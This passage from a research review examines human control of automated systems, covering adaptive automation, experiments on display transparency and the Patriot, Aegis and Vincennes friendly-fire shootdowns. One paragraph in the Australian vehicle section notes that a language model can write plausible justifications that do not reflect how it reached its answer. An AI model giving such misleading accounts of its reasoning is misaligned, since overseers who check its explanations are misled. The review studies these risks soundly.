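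This example is convincing partly because the system responds to only one event, with one manoeuvre that pilots know about before they take off. It does not have to detect whether a pilot is overloaded. The example is therefore much stronger evidence for emergency takeovers that the user has accepted in advance than for software that keeps adjusting the level according to its estimate of the user's state. Sauer's experiment also supports this distinction, since participants found event-triggered changes less stressful than performance-triggered ones. The committee also cites a recommendation by Miller and colleagues to combine adaptable and adaptive automation, taking account of workload, unpredictability and competence.

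Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, a meta-analysis of 35 studies published since 2000, is more favourable to adaptive automation. It reports results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two conditions in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Average benefit (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
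| Reduction in workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

These figures don't show whether users or software should change the level, because Johnson counts changes initiated by either as adaptive and gives no separate estimate for user control. The comparison conditions also include both manual work and fixed automation, so part of the benefit may come from having any automation at all. In the 2009 reconnaissance experiment, static automation alone nearly doubled the share of map changes people noticed.

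The figures also look rough, because all three intervals extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the average, which would be unlikely for outcomes measured in different sets of studies. Sauer's experiment was designed to compare low stress with high, but the paper describes it as a low-stress setting. However, Johnson's finding that performance triggers gave the smallest and least consistent gains does agree with the anxiety that Sauer's participants reported.

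There is even less evidence on skill, as only two of the 35 studies tested how well people could do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and static automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation. Officers who can lower the level could use quiet periods to practise, but they might not choose to.

### From students to commanders

The main argument for user control is that users manage the system more actively, feel more confident and may be more likely to notice unexpected events. Evidence that it improves performance on the main task is much weaker. In RoboFlag, user control had an advantage over restricted interfaces, but this disappeared with eight robots, and neither direct comparison with software control of the level showed a clear gain. User control also takes time, sometimes adds workload, and carries the risk that the user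 will choose a poor level.

Students are reasonable stand-ins for officers when human attention limits performance. In the trial before the 2009 experiment, participants noticed only 13 per cent of map changes that happened while another part of the screen was flashing. Military training would probably raise that figure, because experienced officers know which changes matter, but it would not remove the limit on attention.

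Professional operators have mostly contributed opinions. Ruff and Calhoun report that 19 drone operators reviewed a design that would let an operator move between flying by hand and calling plays by voice. They found it promising, but they were judging it from storyboards and a demonstration. In a later trial, pilots and video-game players spent 90-minute sessions using a version that controlled several drones. They also found it promising, but wanted it to be more flexible and easier to use.

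Students are much less representative of commanders when the choice is a level of automation for weapons. The levels in these experiments governed image analysis, robot movement and tone detection, and the worst consequence of a bad choice for a participant was a lower score. A commander deciding whether a system may launch a missile without approval has to consider the crew, any civilians nearby and the legal responsibility for the shot. Those considerations could lead the commander to choose more automation or less, and participants' preferences in a tone-detection task are poor evidence of which.

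The participants also set levels only for themselves. In many military designs, a commander sets the level and an operator has to work with it. A change made by the commander can surprise the operator as much as one made by software. If choosing the level is what keeps people alert, the commander would benefit, but the commander may not be the one watching the screen.

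## Experiments on how much the system should show

An operator working at a level of automation set by a commander depends heavily on the display to know what the machine is doing. Researchers have tested how much the display should show, usually by varying the information while keeping the level of automation the same. In most of these experiments, software recommends a plan and a person accepts or rejects it. Fuller displays have fairly consistently helped people accept good advice, but they have less reliably helped people reject bad advice, as an officer must when software wrongly recommends firing at an airliner.

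### Judging an agent's plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked participants to defend a base with uncrewed air, ground and sea vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of the eight, outside information such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report made the agent's first choice wrong.

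The basic display showed only the plans. The next one added the agent's reasons in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest display also showed uncertainty by making wedges and vehicle icons see-through and adding notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

The main figures come from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research organisation. The plan-only percentages below are calculated from the gains it reports.

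| Result | Plans only | Plans and reasons | Plans, reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Response time | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Workload | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
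| Trust in the agent's choices | Lowest | Not reliably different from either | Higher than with plans only |

Someone who accepted every recommendation would get five of every eight missions right. At the rates in the table, participants who saw only the plans would average about 5.5, so their own judgement improved little on the software's recommendations. With the fullest display, participants would average 6.9.

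The earlier calculation of when human review is worthwhile used the ratio of the share of wrong recommendations a reviewer rejects to the share of right ones they reject. In this experiment, that ratio rose from about 2.3 to 5.2 and then to 7.4, with no measurable increase in participants' time or effort. This is some of the best evidence that a display can make a reviewer more discerning.

The task favoured transparency, though. The information supporting each recommendation was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so participants could trust what they saw and look for what the agent had left out. Wrong recommendations were also common, which gave participants a good reason to check. Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations with each display, so a single rejection changed that person's score by 33 percentage points.

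In a follow-up study, *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017) showed every participant the agent's reasons and varied what else the display included. One display added a forecast of how each plan would perform on time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. Another added both the forecast and a statement of what the agent did not know and what it had assumed instead, for example that a search would be quick.

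Stowers and colleagues concluded that transparency improved performance, but that showing uncertainty might reduce trust and make the system seem less usable. According to Bhaskara, participants accepted correct recommendations most often with the uncertainty display, but also rated it the least usable. The results came without significance tests, so these differences may be due to chance.

### When an extra detail does harm

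A later experiment with RoboLeader, the software agent that helped participants guide a convoy, shows that displaying slightly more information can undo a benefit. As Bhaskara describes it, one group saw only RoboLeader's recommendation to change route. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third saw both the reason and how old the report was.

Participants who saw only the reason accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw no reason and those who saw both the reason and the age of the report. Wright and colleagues, who ran the experiment, thought the age made the reason ambiguous. An hour-old report of fog may no longer be true, and participants had to decide how much that mattered while also watching for threats and answering messages.

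Participants who saw only the reason trusted RoboLeader less than those who also saw the report's age, and they rated the system as less usable than either of the other groups did. A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen a display that led to more wrong acceptances. However, when the researchers combined correct acceptances and correct rejections into one score, showing the reason was only marginally better than showing none.

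*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot on a display that had four versions, based on the levels of the SAT model. Showing the robot's predictions as well as its reasons helped participants understand what it was doing and anticipate what it would do next. Adding information about uncertainty did not improve either any further. Workload did not change. Participants never had to correct the robot, so the experiment could not show whether better awareness would have led to better decisions.

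These results make it hard to give a general rule about showing uncertainty. Doing so produced the largest gain in rejecting wrong plans in Mercado's experiment, but little or no benefit elsewhere. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) found that showing how confident the software was in each piece of advice did not improve accuracy. The kind of uncertainty shown may explain some of the difference, because a note about fog gives the user something specific to check, while a low confidence rating only warns them to be careful.

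### The Australian vehicle experiments

Tatasciore, Loft and their colleagues at the University of Western Australia have run a series of experiments on a single task, which makes their results easier to combine. The participant chooses between two uncrewed vehicles for a search mission. The better choice depends on how quickly each vehicle would arrive, how easily others could detect it, and how much fuel it would use. Each mission gives these factors different weights, and conditions on the route, such as rain, can change a vehicle's scores. Software called the Recommender suggests which vehicle to choose.

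Suppose arrival time has 80 per cent of the weight. Vehicle 1 would take 20 minutes and vehicle 2 would take 24, but rain on vehicle 1's route adds six minutes, so vehicle 2 would arrive first, in 24 minutes rather than 26. If the Recommender leaves out the rain, it will recommend vehicle 1. A sparse display shows only how the Recommender weighted the three factors, so the participant has to notice the rain on the map and recalculate the arrival time. A full display also has a bar for each vehicle's score, with a symbol for every condition the Recommender included. Vehicle 1's bar stands at 20 with no rain symbol above it, so a participant who compares the bar with the map can see the mistake.

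In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues pooled the results of six of their experiments. On average, the full display helped participants tell right advice from wrong, sped up their correct decisions, reduced their workload and raised their trust. But nearly all the gain in accuracy came from participants accepting right advice more often. They were not reliably better at rejecting wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the Recommender.

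The effect of this on a weapon crew would depend on what the software recommends. If it recommends firing, a similar display might help the crew miss fewer attackers without reducing the number of wrong shots. If it recommends holding fire, accepting more correct advice would protect more airliners, but the crew would be no better at spotting an attacker that the software had called harmless. A single accuracy score would not show which kind of error the display had reduced.

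Mercado's participants did get much better at rejecting wrong advice. One likely reason for the difference is that the Recommender's mistakes appear inside the display. A bar with a missing symbol or a wrong number looks as orderly as a correct one, so the participant has to compare it with the map to find the fault. The Recommender was also right more often than Mercado's agent, so participants had less reason to suspect it.

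Other results from the group and its colleagues bear on military use:

- **Time pressure and other tasks.** The full display did not make up for the accuracy that participants lost when they had little time or had to do something else as well.
- **Risk.** In an experiment by Loft and colleagues, participants checked advice more and rejected more wrong advice when mistakes cost them more.
- **Unreliable software.** Transparency can reduce people's tendency to reject right advice from software that often makes mistakes, according to Tatasciore and colleagues.

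The finding on time pressure is the biggest problem for a system in veto mode. A better display may still help people in a hurry, but designers cannot expect it to offset the effect of a short countdown.

A language model can write a plausible justification that does not reflect how it reached its answer. The Recommender's bars, by contrast, come from the same calculation as its advice, so a careful user can find traces of an error in them. A user who checks a language model's justification and finds nothing wrong has learned less than one who checks the bars, and may be more confident than before. The gains from the Australian displays therefore may not extend to fluent written advice.

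### Letting users choose what they see

Users who can set the level of automation might also decide how much the system shows them. Tatasciore and colleagues expected this choice to help, reasoning that people who ask for information think it worth having and so would study it more closely than information that simply appears. They tested this in two experiments with the Recommender, which gave the right advice on 80 per cent of missions. Each participant completed 50 missions with the sparse display, 50 with the full one and 50 with a choice between them.

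| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 88 |
| Order of the fixed displays | Mixed at random | In separate blocks |
| How users chose | Before seeing the advice | At any time, starting from the sparse display |
| Missions on which they chose the full display | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 | 12 |

In the first experiment, participants accepted 88 per cent of correct recommendations with the sparse display, 92 per cent with the full one and 91 per cent when they could choose. The share of wrong recommendations they rejected did not differ significantly between the three, though the average was highest with the sparse display. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong did not differ either, and the full display had mainly made them more willing to agree.

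Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that their design had hidden a real benefit. Participants had studied each mission for six seconds before the advice appeared, and the two fixed displays had alternated unpredictably. The second experiment removed both features. Participants again accepted more right advice with the full display and with a choice than with the sparse display. The overall test for a difference in telling right advice from wrong fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). In a separate comparison of the two fixed displays, participants made this distinction better with the full one, which fits the group's earlier work. They made it no better with a choice than with either fixed display.

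The experiments were better at measuring how people respond to right advice than to wrong advice, because only ten of the 50 missions with each display had a wrong recommendation. The experiments could easily have missed a modest improvement in catching errors.

In the first experiment, participants did tend, sensibly, to choose the full display for missions they rated as harder. They rated each mission's difficulty from 1 to 10 before choosing, and the missions for which they chose the full display averaged 5.5, compared with 3.9 for the others. But they barely responded to risk, even though a mistake on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus. They chose the full display on 40 per cent of missions labelled high-risk and 37 per cent of those labelled low-risk, a difference that was not statistically significant.

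The choice also seemed to take some effort. Participants in the first experiment reported more workload after the block with a choice, even though it was half as long as the block without one. The second experiment, which measured workload after every mission, found no such increase.

The results of an earlier experiment by Vered and colleagues were more favorable to choice. People who could ask for information as they needed it decided faster and trusted the system more than people who had to step through all of it in a fixed order. Accuracy was about the same. But stepping through a fixed sequence of screens is slow, so the gain in speed may come from avoiding the sequence.

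The Australian results weaken one argument in the wider case for user control, that the act of choosing improves decisions by keeping people engaged. That argument already rested on a slight gain in one drone experiment. The results do not refute it, because asking for more information is a much smaller step than deciding what a machine may do without approval. They also give no reason to deny users the choice, which did not measurably reduce accuracy.

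The response to risk matters more for design. Students playing for a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars may not behave as officers would with lives at stake, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will look more closely whenever the stakes rise. A commander could set a minimum display for each task, much as TNO's working agreements set bounds on the level of automation, and leave operators free to ask for more. Neither experiment tested a similar arrangement, in which users start with the full display and can hide parts of it.

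### The pattern across studies

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched two decades of research and found 17 experiments that met their criteria, about half of them on military tasks. They sorted the experiments by what participants had to do:

| Participant's job | Experiments | Effect of more transparency |
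|---|---|---|
| Respond to the software's proposals | 6 | Better decisions about which proposals to accept, with no added workload; mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise, and step in when necessary | 5 | Moderately positive for awareness, workload and performance |
| Monitor only | 6 | Unclear; few measured performance |

None of the experiments found that transparency made decisions about proposals less accurate, and only two found that it raised workload. But extra reading can slow people down even when it doesn't raise their measured workload. In one experiment on a task like Mercado's, participants took longer to respond when they had more information.

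The favourable pattern also comes mostly from people who were not experts in the work, who were the participants in 12 of the 17 experiments. The experiments had between 10 and 176 participants. Van de Merwe and colleagues could not combine the results statistically because they were reported in different ways.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that a later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found a large average benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. The meta-analysis also found that transparency improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation. Greater dependence may account for part of the gain in accuracy, since it helps when the software is right, but it becomes dangerous if the software starts making mistakes that the display does not reveal.

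In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from a system that steers ships away from collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's doctoral dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected the navigators' awareness and task performance but not their workload. Reading a system's intentions is only part of a navigator's job, but the result suggests that transparency can benefit professionals as well as students who are new to a task.

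### Whether the need grows with automation

Most of these experiments show whether a fuller display helps at one level of automation. Testing the claim that more autonomy requires more transparency takes an experiment that varies both the display and the level. Suppose a fuller display helps operators stop ten more wrong shots in every 100 in consent mode. If it helps them stop 25 more in veto mode, transparency has become more valuable as automation has increased. If the gain is also ten in veto mode, the display is still worth having, but the claim is wrong.

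Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, came close to doing this. They knew of no earlier experiment that had separated the effect of extra information from that of a recommendation. Their 142 students did the vehicle task with no extra information, a medium amount or a large amount. Each student did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without.

Gegoff and colleagues found that, with a recommendation, students who had extra information chose the right vehicle more often than those who had none. Without a recommendation, extra information made no significant difference. These results tended to go against the researchers' prediction that information might help more when there was no recommendation, because people would have to think for themselves.

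This only weakly supports the claim that more automation calls for more transparency. A significant effect in one condition and a non-significant one in another do not show that the two effects differ, and the direct test of that difference gave a p-value of 0.28. Both conditions were also at the low end of the ten-level scale, since nothing happened without the student's decision.

Recommendations may make people slightly less careful. Students who had extra information also had to say on each mission whether it was accurate. They got this right on 94 per cent of missions without a recommendation and 93 per cent with one, a statistically significant difference. A recommendation still helped them choose, raising the share of right choices from 85 to 89 per cent. Following the software every time would have given 82.5 per cent, so students and software together did better than either alone.

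The design of the display mattered more for speed than the amount of information in it. Students took 14.2 seconds to reach a correct decision with no extra information, 19.9 seconds with the medium amount and 15.7 seconds with the large amount. The medium display showed only each vehicle's final scores. The large one also used simple symbols to show how the software had reached those scores, which probably saved students from working it out themselves. If an officer has only 20 seconds to veto, the four-second difference between those two displays could determine whether the officer acts in time.

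Experiments in nuclear control rooms, which van de Merwe and colleagues include in their review, had results opposite to the student results. In two of them, Skraaning and Jamieson gave licensed operators more information about the automatic devices that controlled individual parts of a plant. The operators responded faster to faults, noticed more of them and reported less workload. A third experiment used software that ran a cold start-up of the whole plant. With two extra displays of the software's past and current activities, operators handled disturbances no better than without them, and they noticed and checked fewer changes in the plant.

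Transparency appeared to help less when the automation did more, but the three experiments cannot separate the effect of more automation from the effect of putting the information in a worse place. For individual devices, much of the information appeared next to the device on the operators' usual screens. For the whole plant, it appeared on separate displays, which may have drawn attention away from the plant itself.

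The evidence in this review is strongest where people approve or reject the machine's proposals, and it weakens as the machine takes over more of the work. It is weakest where people only monitor, which is where advocates of transparency think transparency matters most. A direct test would give trained crews the same sparse and full displays in both consent and veto mode, with the same time limit and the same rare errors. It would count the wrong actions the crews stopped and the right ones they blocked.

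## Patriot and Aegis: air defence crews and their automatic modes

Air defence crews have been able to choose between consent and veto modes for about 40 years, and some of their mistakes have killed people. Much of the public record concerns two American systems, Patriot and Aegis. Patriot is a mobile Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Aegis links the radars and weapons of Navy cruisers and destroyers. Patriot crews have acted on false information from their system, while an Aegis crew shot down an airliner after misreading information that was largely correct.

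### The modes and who sets them

John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). *Army of None* (2018), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, lists four modes for Aegis.

| System and mode | What a person does | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Authorises each engagement | No shot |
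| Patriot, automatic | Can halt an engagement | The missile leaves |
| Aegis, Manual, Semi-Auto and Auto SM | Acts before each launch; the machine does more of the preparation in each successive mode | No shot |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | Can interrupt | The missile leaves if the target fits rules the crew has switched on |

Soldiers in a control station switch Patriot's automatic mode on and off, but their orders determine when they do so. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because incoming ballistic missiles left too little time for crews to work through each step. Hawley thinks apparent success against Iraqi Scuds then made the Army complacent. On an Aegis ship, the captain decides which mode to use and which rules are active.

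Patriot's screen shows the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. A soldier therefore sees a missile symbol and has to query the system to find out why it displayed that symbol.

Patriot's automatic mode is also mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence what it does. Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where hardly anything else flies. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, so its software is much more likely to mistake one object for another.

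### The Tornado

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, two British Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait while a Patriot crew watched for ballistic missiles. As the second Tornado began its descent, the crew saw it marked as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" (IFF) query, got no reply and fired, killing both men on board the Tornado.

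The crew had followed their rules of engagement, according to the British board of inquiry, whose findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The board identified several contributory factors:

- **Classification.** The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit an aircraft coming in to land. The board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
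- **Identification.** The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send encrypted queries, but it lacked the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- **Information.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had only a radio relay through another battery, and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
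- **Training.** Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised on generic threats and not on recognising false alarms.
- **Procedure.** The rules let the battery fire in self-defence without strong enough safeguards for friendly aircraft. The procedures for returning aircraft took no account of where the Patriots were.

The board's summary does not specify the mode, but it describes the crew deciding to launch. If the crew did make that decision, their approval added little, because they had no independent evidence and had learned to trust the label.

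Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The British board put it at about one minute, and thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The difference matters for design because a crew can query a track or call another unit in a minute, but can barely read a warning in ten seconds.

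### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. Units in effect created a consent mode by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting their launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Eleven days later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the predicted target, found no missile there, locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

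On this account, the software had reported a missile where there was nothing, rather than misclassifying the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. Hawley doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

The standby arrangement failed because the order "ready" described the launcher's state but, in automatic mode, also gave permission to fire. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. In the TNO naval design, too, changing one setting can alter what another does. A display that showed "launchers ready: system will fire" before the order took effect might have prevented this death. A better explanation of the track would have helped only if it had exposed the interference.

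An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because it judged that there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, since the crew did what the Army had trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005) identified three shortfalls in Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. Identification friend or foe (IFF) worked very badly, and air defence systems shared too little information. Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic way of operating also suited heavy missile attacks better than this war, in which Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

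With those numbers, even a very reliable classifier is dangerous. If software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so roughly three in ten of its missile warnings would be false. A crew trained to trust every warning would have no way to tell the false warnings from the real ones. The Board recommended more operator involvement and control.

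### Hawley's explanation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army Research Laboratory gave the question to Hawley's team.

The team's explanation, in Hawley's 2007 report, starts years before the war. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators without checking whether they could do it. Operational tests then showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor told crews about it. Training consisted largely of drills in set routines, and the Army put inexperienced people in key positions. By 2003, crews had little reason to doubt the system and were not very skilled at checking it.

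Other evidence supports parts of this account. The British board criticised the same habit of trust. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' skill at tracking everything else in the air. But Hawley's team worked backwards from the accidents, and crews with the same training also intercepted nine real missiles. Hawley had also warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so the explanation vindicates his earlier advice as well as analysing the accidents.

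Hawley proposed a form of adaptable automation for Patriot in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command* (1994). It would let operators set the level anywhere between the semi-automatic and automatic modes, and set it separately for groups of tasks or tracks. They could, for example, identify some tracks almost by hand, then let the machine engage them. Hawley's group was building a simulator to test the idea when the money ran out. Hawley was not sure that it would fix operators' loss of awareness.

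Separate automation settings for each class of threat probably would not have saved either aircraft on their own. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already controlled the decision to fire. In the second case, the false track was classified as a ballistic missile, and even with separate settings, a commander would have had good reason to leave that class on automatic.

### What the Army changed

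After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements, forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. They did not fire again during that phase of the war. However, Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for such approval, so the rule prevented further accidents largely by keeping Patriot from firing. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

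The Army also rewrote software, added oversight to the chain of decisions, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Two people in a van had until then made the firing decisions, and the Army tried giving these to a new battalion-level team modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser.

In trials in 2006 and 2007, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common, according to Hawley. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found in *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* that Patriot worked much better with other forces' systems than it had in 2002. But the new software increased some operators' workload, and some operations demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. *PATRIOT/MEADS CAP* describes a later test in which an operator classified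 an anti-radiation missile by hand and operators made procedural errors.

In *Patriot*, covering 2013, DOT&E judged training inadequate for complex engagements. The Army had worsened the problem by transferring many experienced operators out of the unit before the trial. DOT&E repeated this judgement about training in *PAC-3* in 2017, after a trial in which Patriot hit all five of its flight-test targets.

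The Air Force took away the crews' authority to fire after the second shootdown, but 14 years later the Army had still not trained them well enough to decide whether to fire in a complicated fight. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to.

### The Vincennes

Leaving the decision to fire to people does not solve the problem either. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The captain made that decision, and the ship was not firing automatically.

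The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the ship's recorded data, which showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. Crew members told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter, and then that it was descending towards the ship. An operator had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because he had left his equipment set to the airfield's range after the airliner moved away. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led people to distort what they saw without realising it.

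People therefore made both the classification error and the decision to fire, though the display contributed. The large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read it as a number on a small panel and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. All the information was available, but the display was not transparent about the most important fact. The captain was directing a gun battle at the same time and relied on what his team told him. He had less than four minutes between first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire.

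Software working from the recorded altitudes would not have reported a descent. But an automatic mode might still have fired on the airliner, depending on its rules. The aircraft was approaching a ship in combat and had not answered radio warnings, which might have been enough to satisfy a crude rule.

Afterwards the Navy considered showing altitude on the large screens and paid for years of research on displays and team decisions under stress. The accident became a standard example in research on people and automation. But Hawley's team found no mention of it in 20 years of the Army's human-factors assessments of Patriot.

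### Deciding before the attack

A missile skimming the waves at 300 metres a second may come over a ship's radar horizon only 30 kilometres away, which leaves the crew about 100 seconds. Aegis crews therefore write rules in advance, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. A rule might cover any track in a given sector that is flying low and fast towards the ship and gives no friendly IFF reply. Scharre describes crews tailoring the rules to the region and the expected threat. The captain can leave a rule off in busy peacetime airspace, use it only to speed up a launch that a person still has to order, or let the system fire by itself in Auto-Special. This is adaptable automation in operational use, and it resembles the working agreements in the TNO design.

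Scharre argues that Aegis crews use automation to carry out their captain's intentions, while Patriot crews in 2003 had come to leave judgement to the machine. He thinks this difference in culture and training is a large part of why Aegis has a better record with its automatic modes.

The claim is plausible, and the Army's decision to copy the Aegis combat centre suggests that the Army saw value in it. But culture is hard to separate from circumstances. An Aegis captain has a large team in the same room and the ship's own sensors, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was small and had a bad radio link. Most ships are seldom under missile attack, so they can often keep their automatic mode switched off. If Aegis crews rarely use Auto-Special, they will have few accidents in it, whatever their culture.

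### The Gettysburg

Aegis crews had their longest spell of combat in the Red Sea campaign against Yemen's Houthi forces. On 22 December 2024, local time, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The first destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the second missed another by one or two aircraft lengths. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

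The Navy published its investigation in December 2025 with many of the conclusions blacked out. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people who challenge a doubtful decision. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives more of the detail:

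- **Classification.** The crew took the jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. Some of them believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.
- **Mode.** The investigators held the captain responsible for the decision to shoot. The published findings do not blame an automatic mode.
- **Display.** IFF and the data link that shares aircraft positions had both been failing. The people on watch did not know that IFF was not working.
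- **Training.** The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group.
- **Command.** The captain had lost track of the situation and his team could not help him regain it. Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

Air Force Times reports that the group's battle watch captain did not order a stop until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* noted soon after the accident that the cruiser had far better sensors and networks than the Vincennes. These were of little use to people who did not know which of them were working. Suppose that friendly aircraft answer an IFF query 99 per cent of the time and enemy missiles never do. Silence then multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 100. If the equipment fails half the time, silence only about doubles those odds. An officer who does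 not know about the fault will treat weak evidence as nearly conclusive.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced much the same problem, because the aircraft's transponder was faulty and the battery was missing codes. Research on transparency has concentrated on showing a machine's reasons and its confidence. These two accidents suggest that crews also need to see whether the inputs behind an identification are working. A single warning light could show this even when crews have only seconds.

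The Navy relieved the captain about a month later. By December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including an IFF problem that also affected other ships, and had started 15 training initiatives. It is too early to tell whether these changes have made another such accident less likely.

The case also weakens the claim about Aegis's culture. Preparing rules in advance may keep automatic fire under control, but that night a crew from the same community failed to question its captain's decision. Officers told reporters that more than 30 surface warships had taken part in the fighting, so one ship's failure may be weak evidence about the rest.

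### Causes and rates

After an accident, investigators can recover recordings, examine equipment and work out which changes would have prevented it. The British board, for example, could say with some confidence that an encrypted IFF reply would have saved the Tornado. Ranking the causes is harder, because each of these accidents required several failures at once, and removing any one of them might have prevented the accident.

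Hawley calculates that two of the 11 US Patriot engagements in 2003, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Measured against 41,000 sorties, the same two shootdowns come to about one in 20,500. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how often Patriot was wrong when it fired, while the second measures the risk per sortie. The 18 per cent figure is also very uncertain, because if each engagement is treated as an independent trial, two errors in 11 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 2 and 52 per cent.

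Accident reports also leave out the occasions when the crew stopped a wrong shot. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses in automatic mode in 1991, but nobody seems to have counted them. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that automation has reduced air defence operators to a minimal role in decisions to fire. The incidents they examine include the Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns, and the airliners brought down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. These cases can show how human control fails, but because each ended with an aircraft shot down, they cannot show how often it works.

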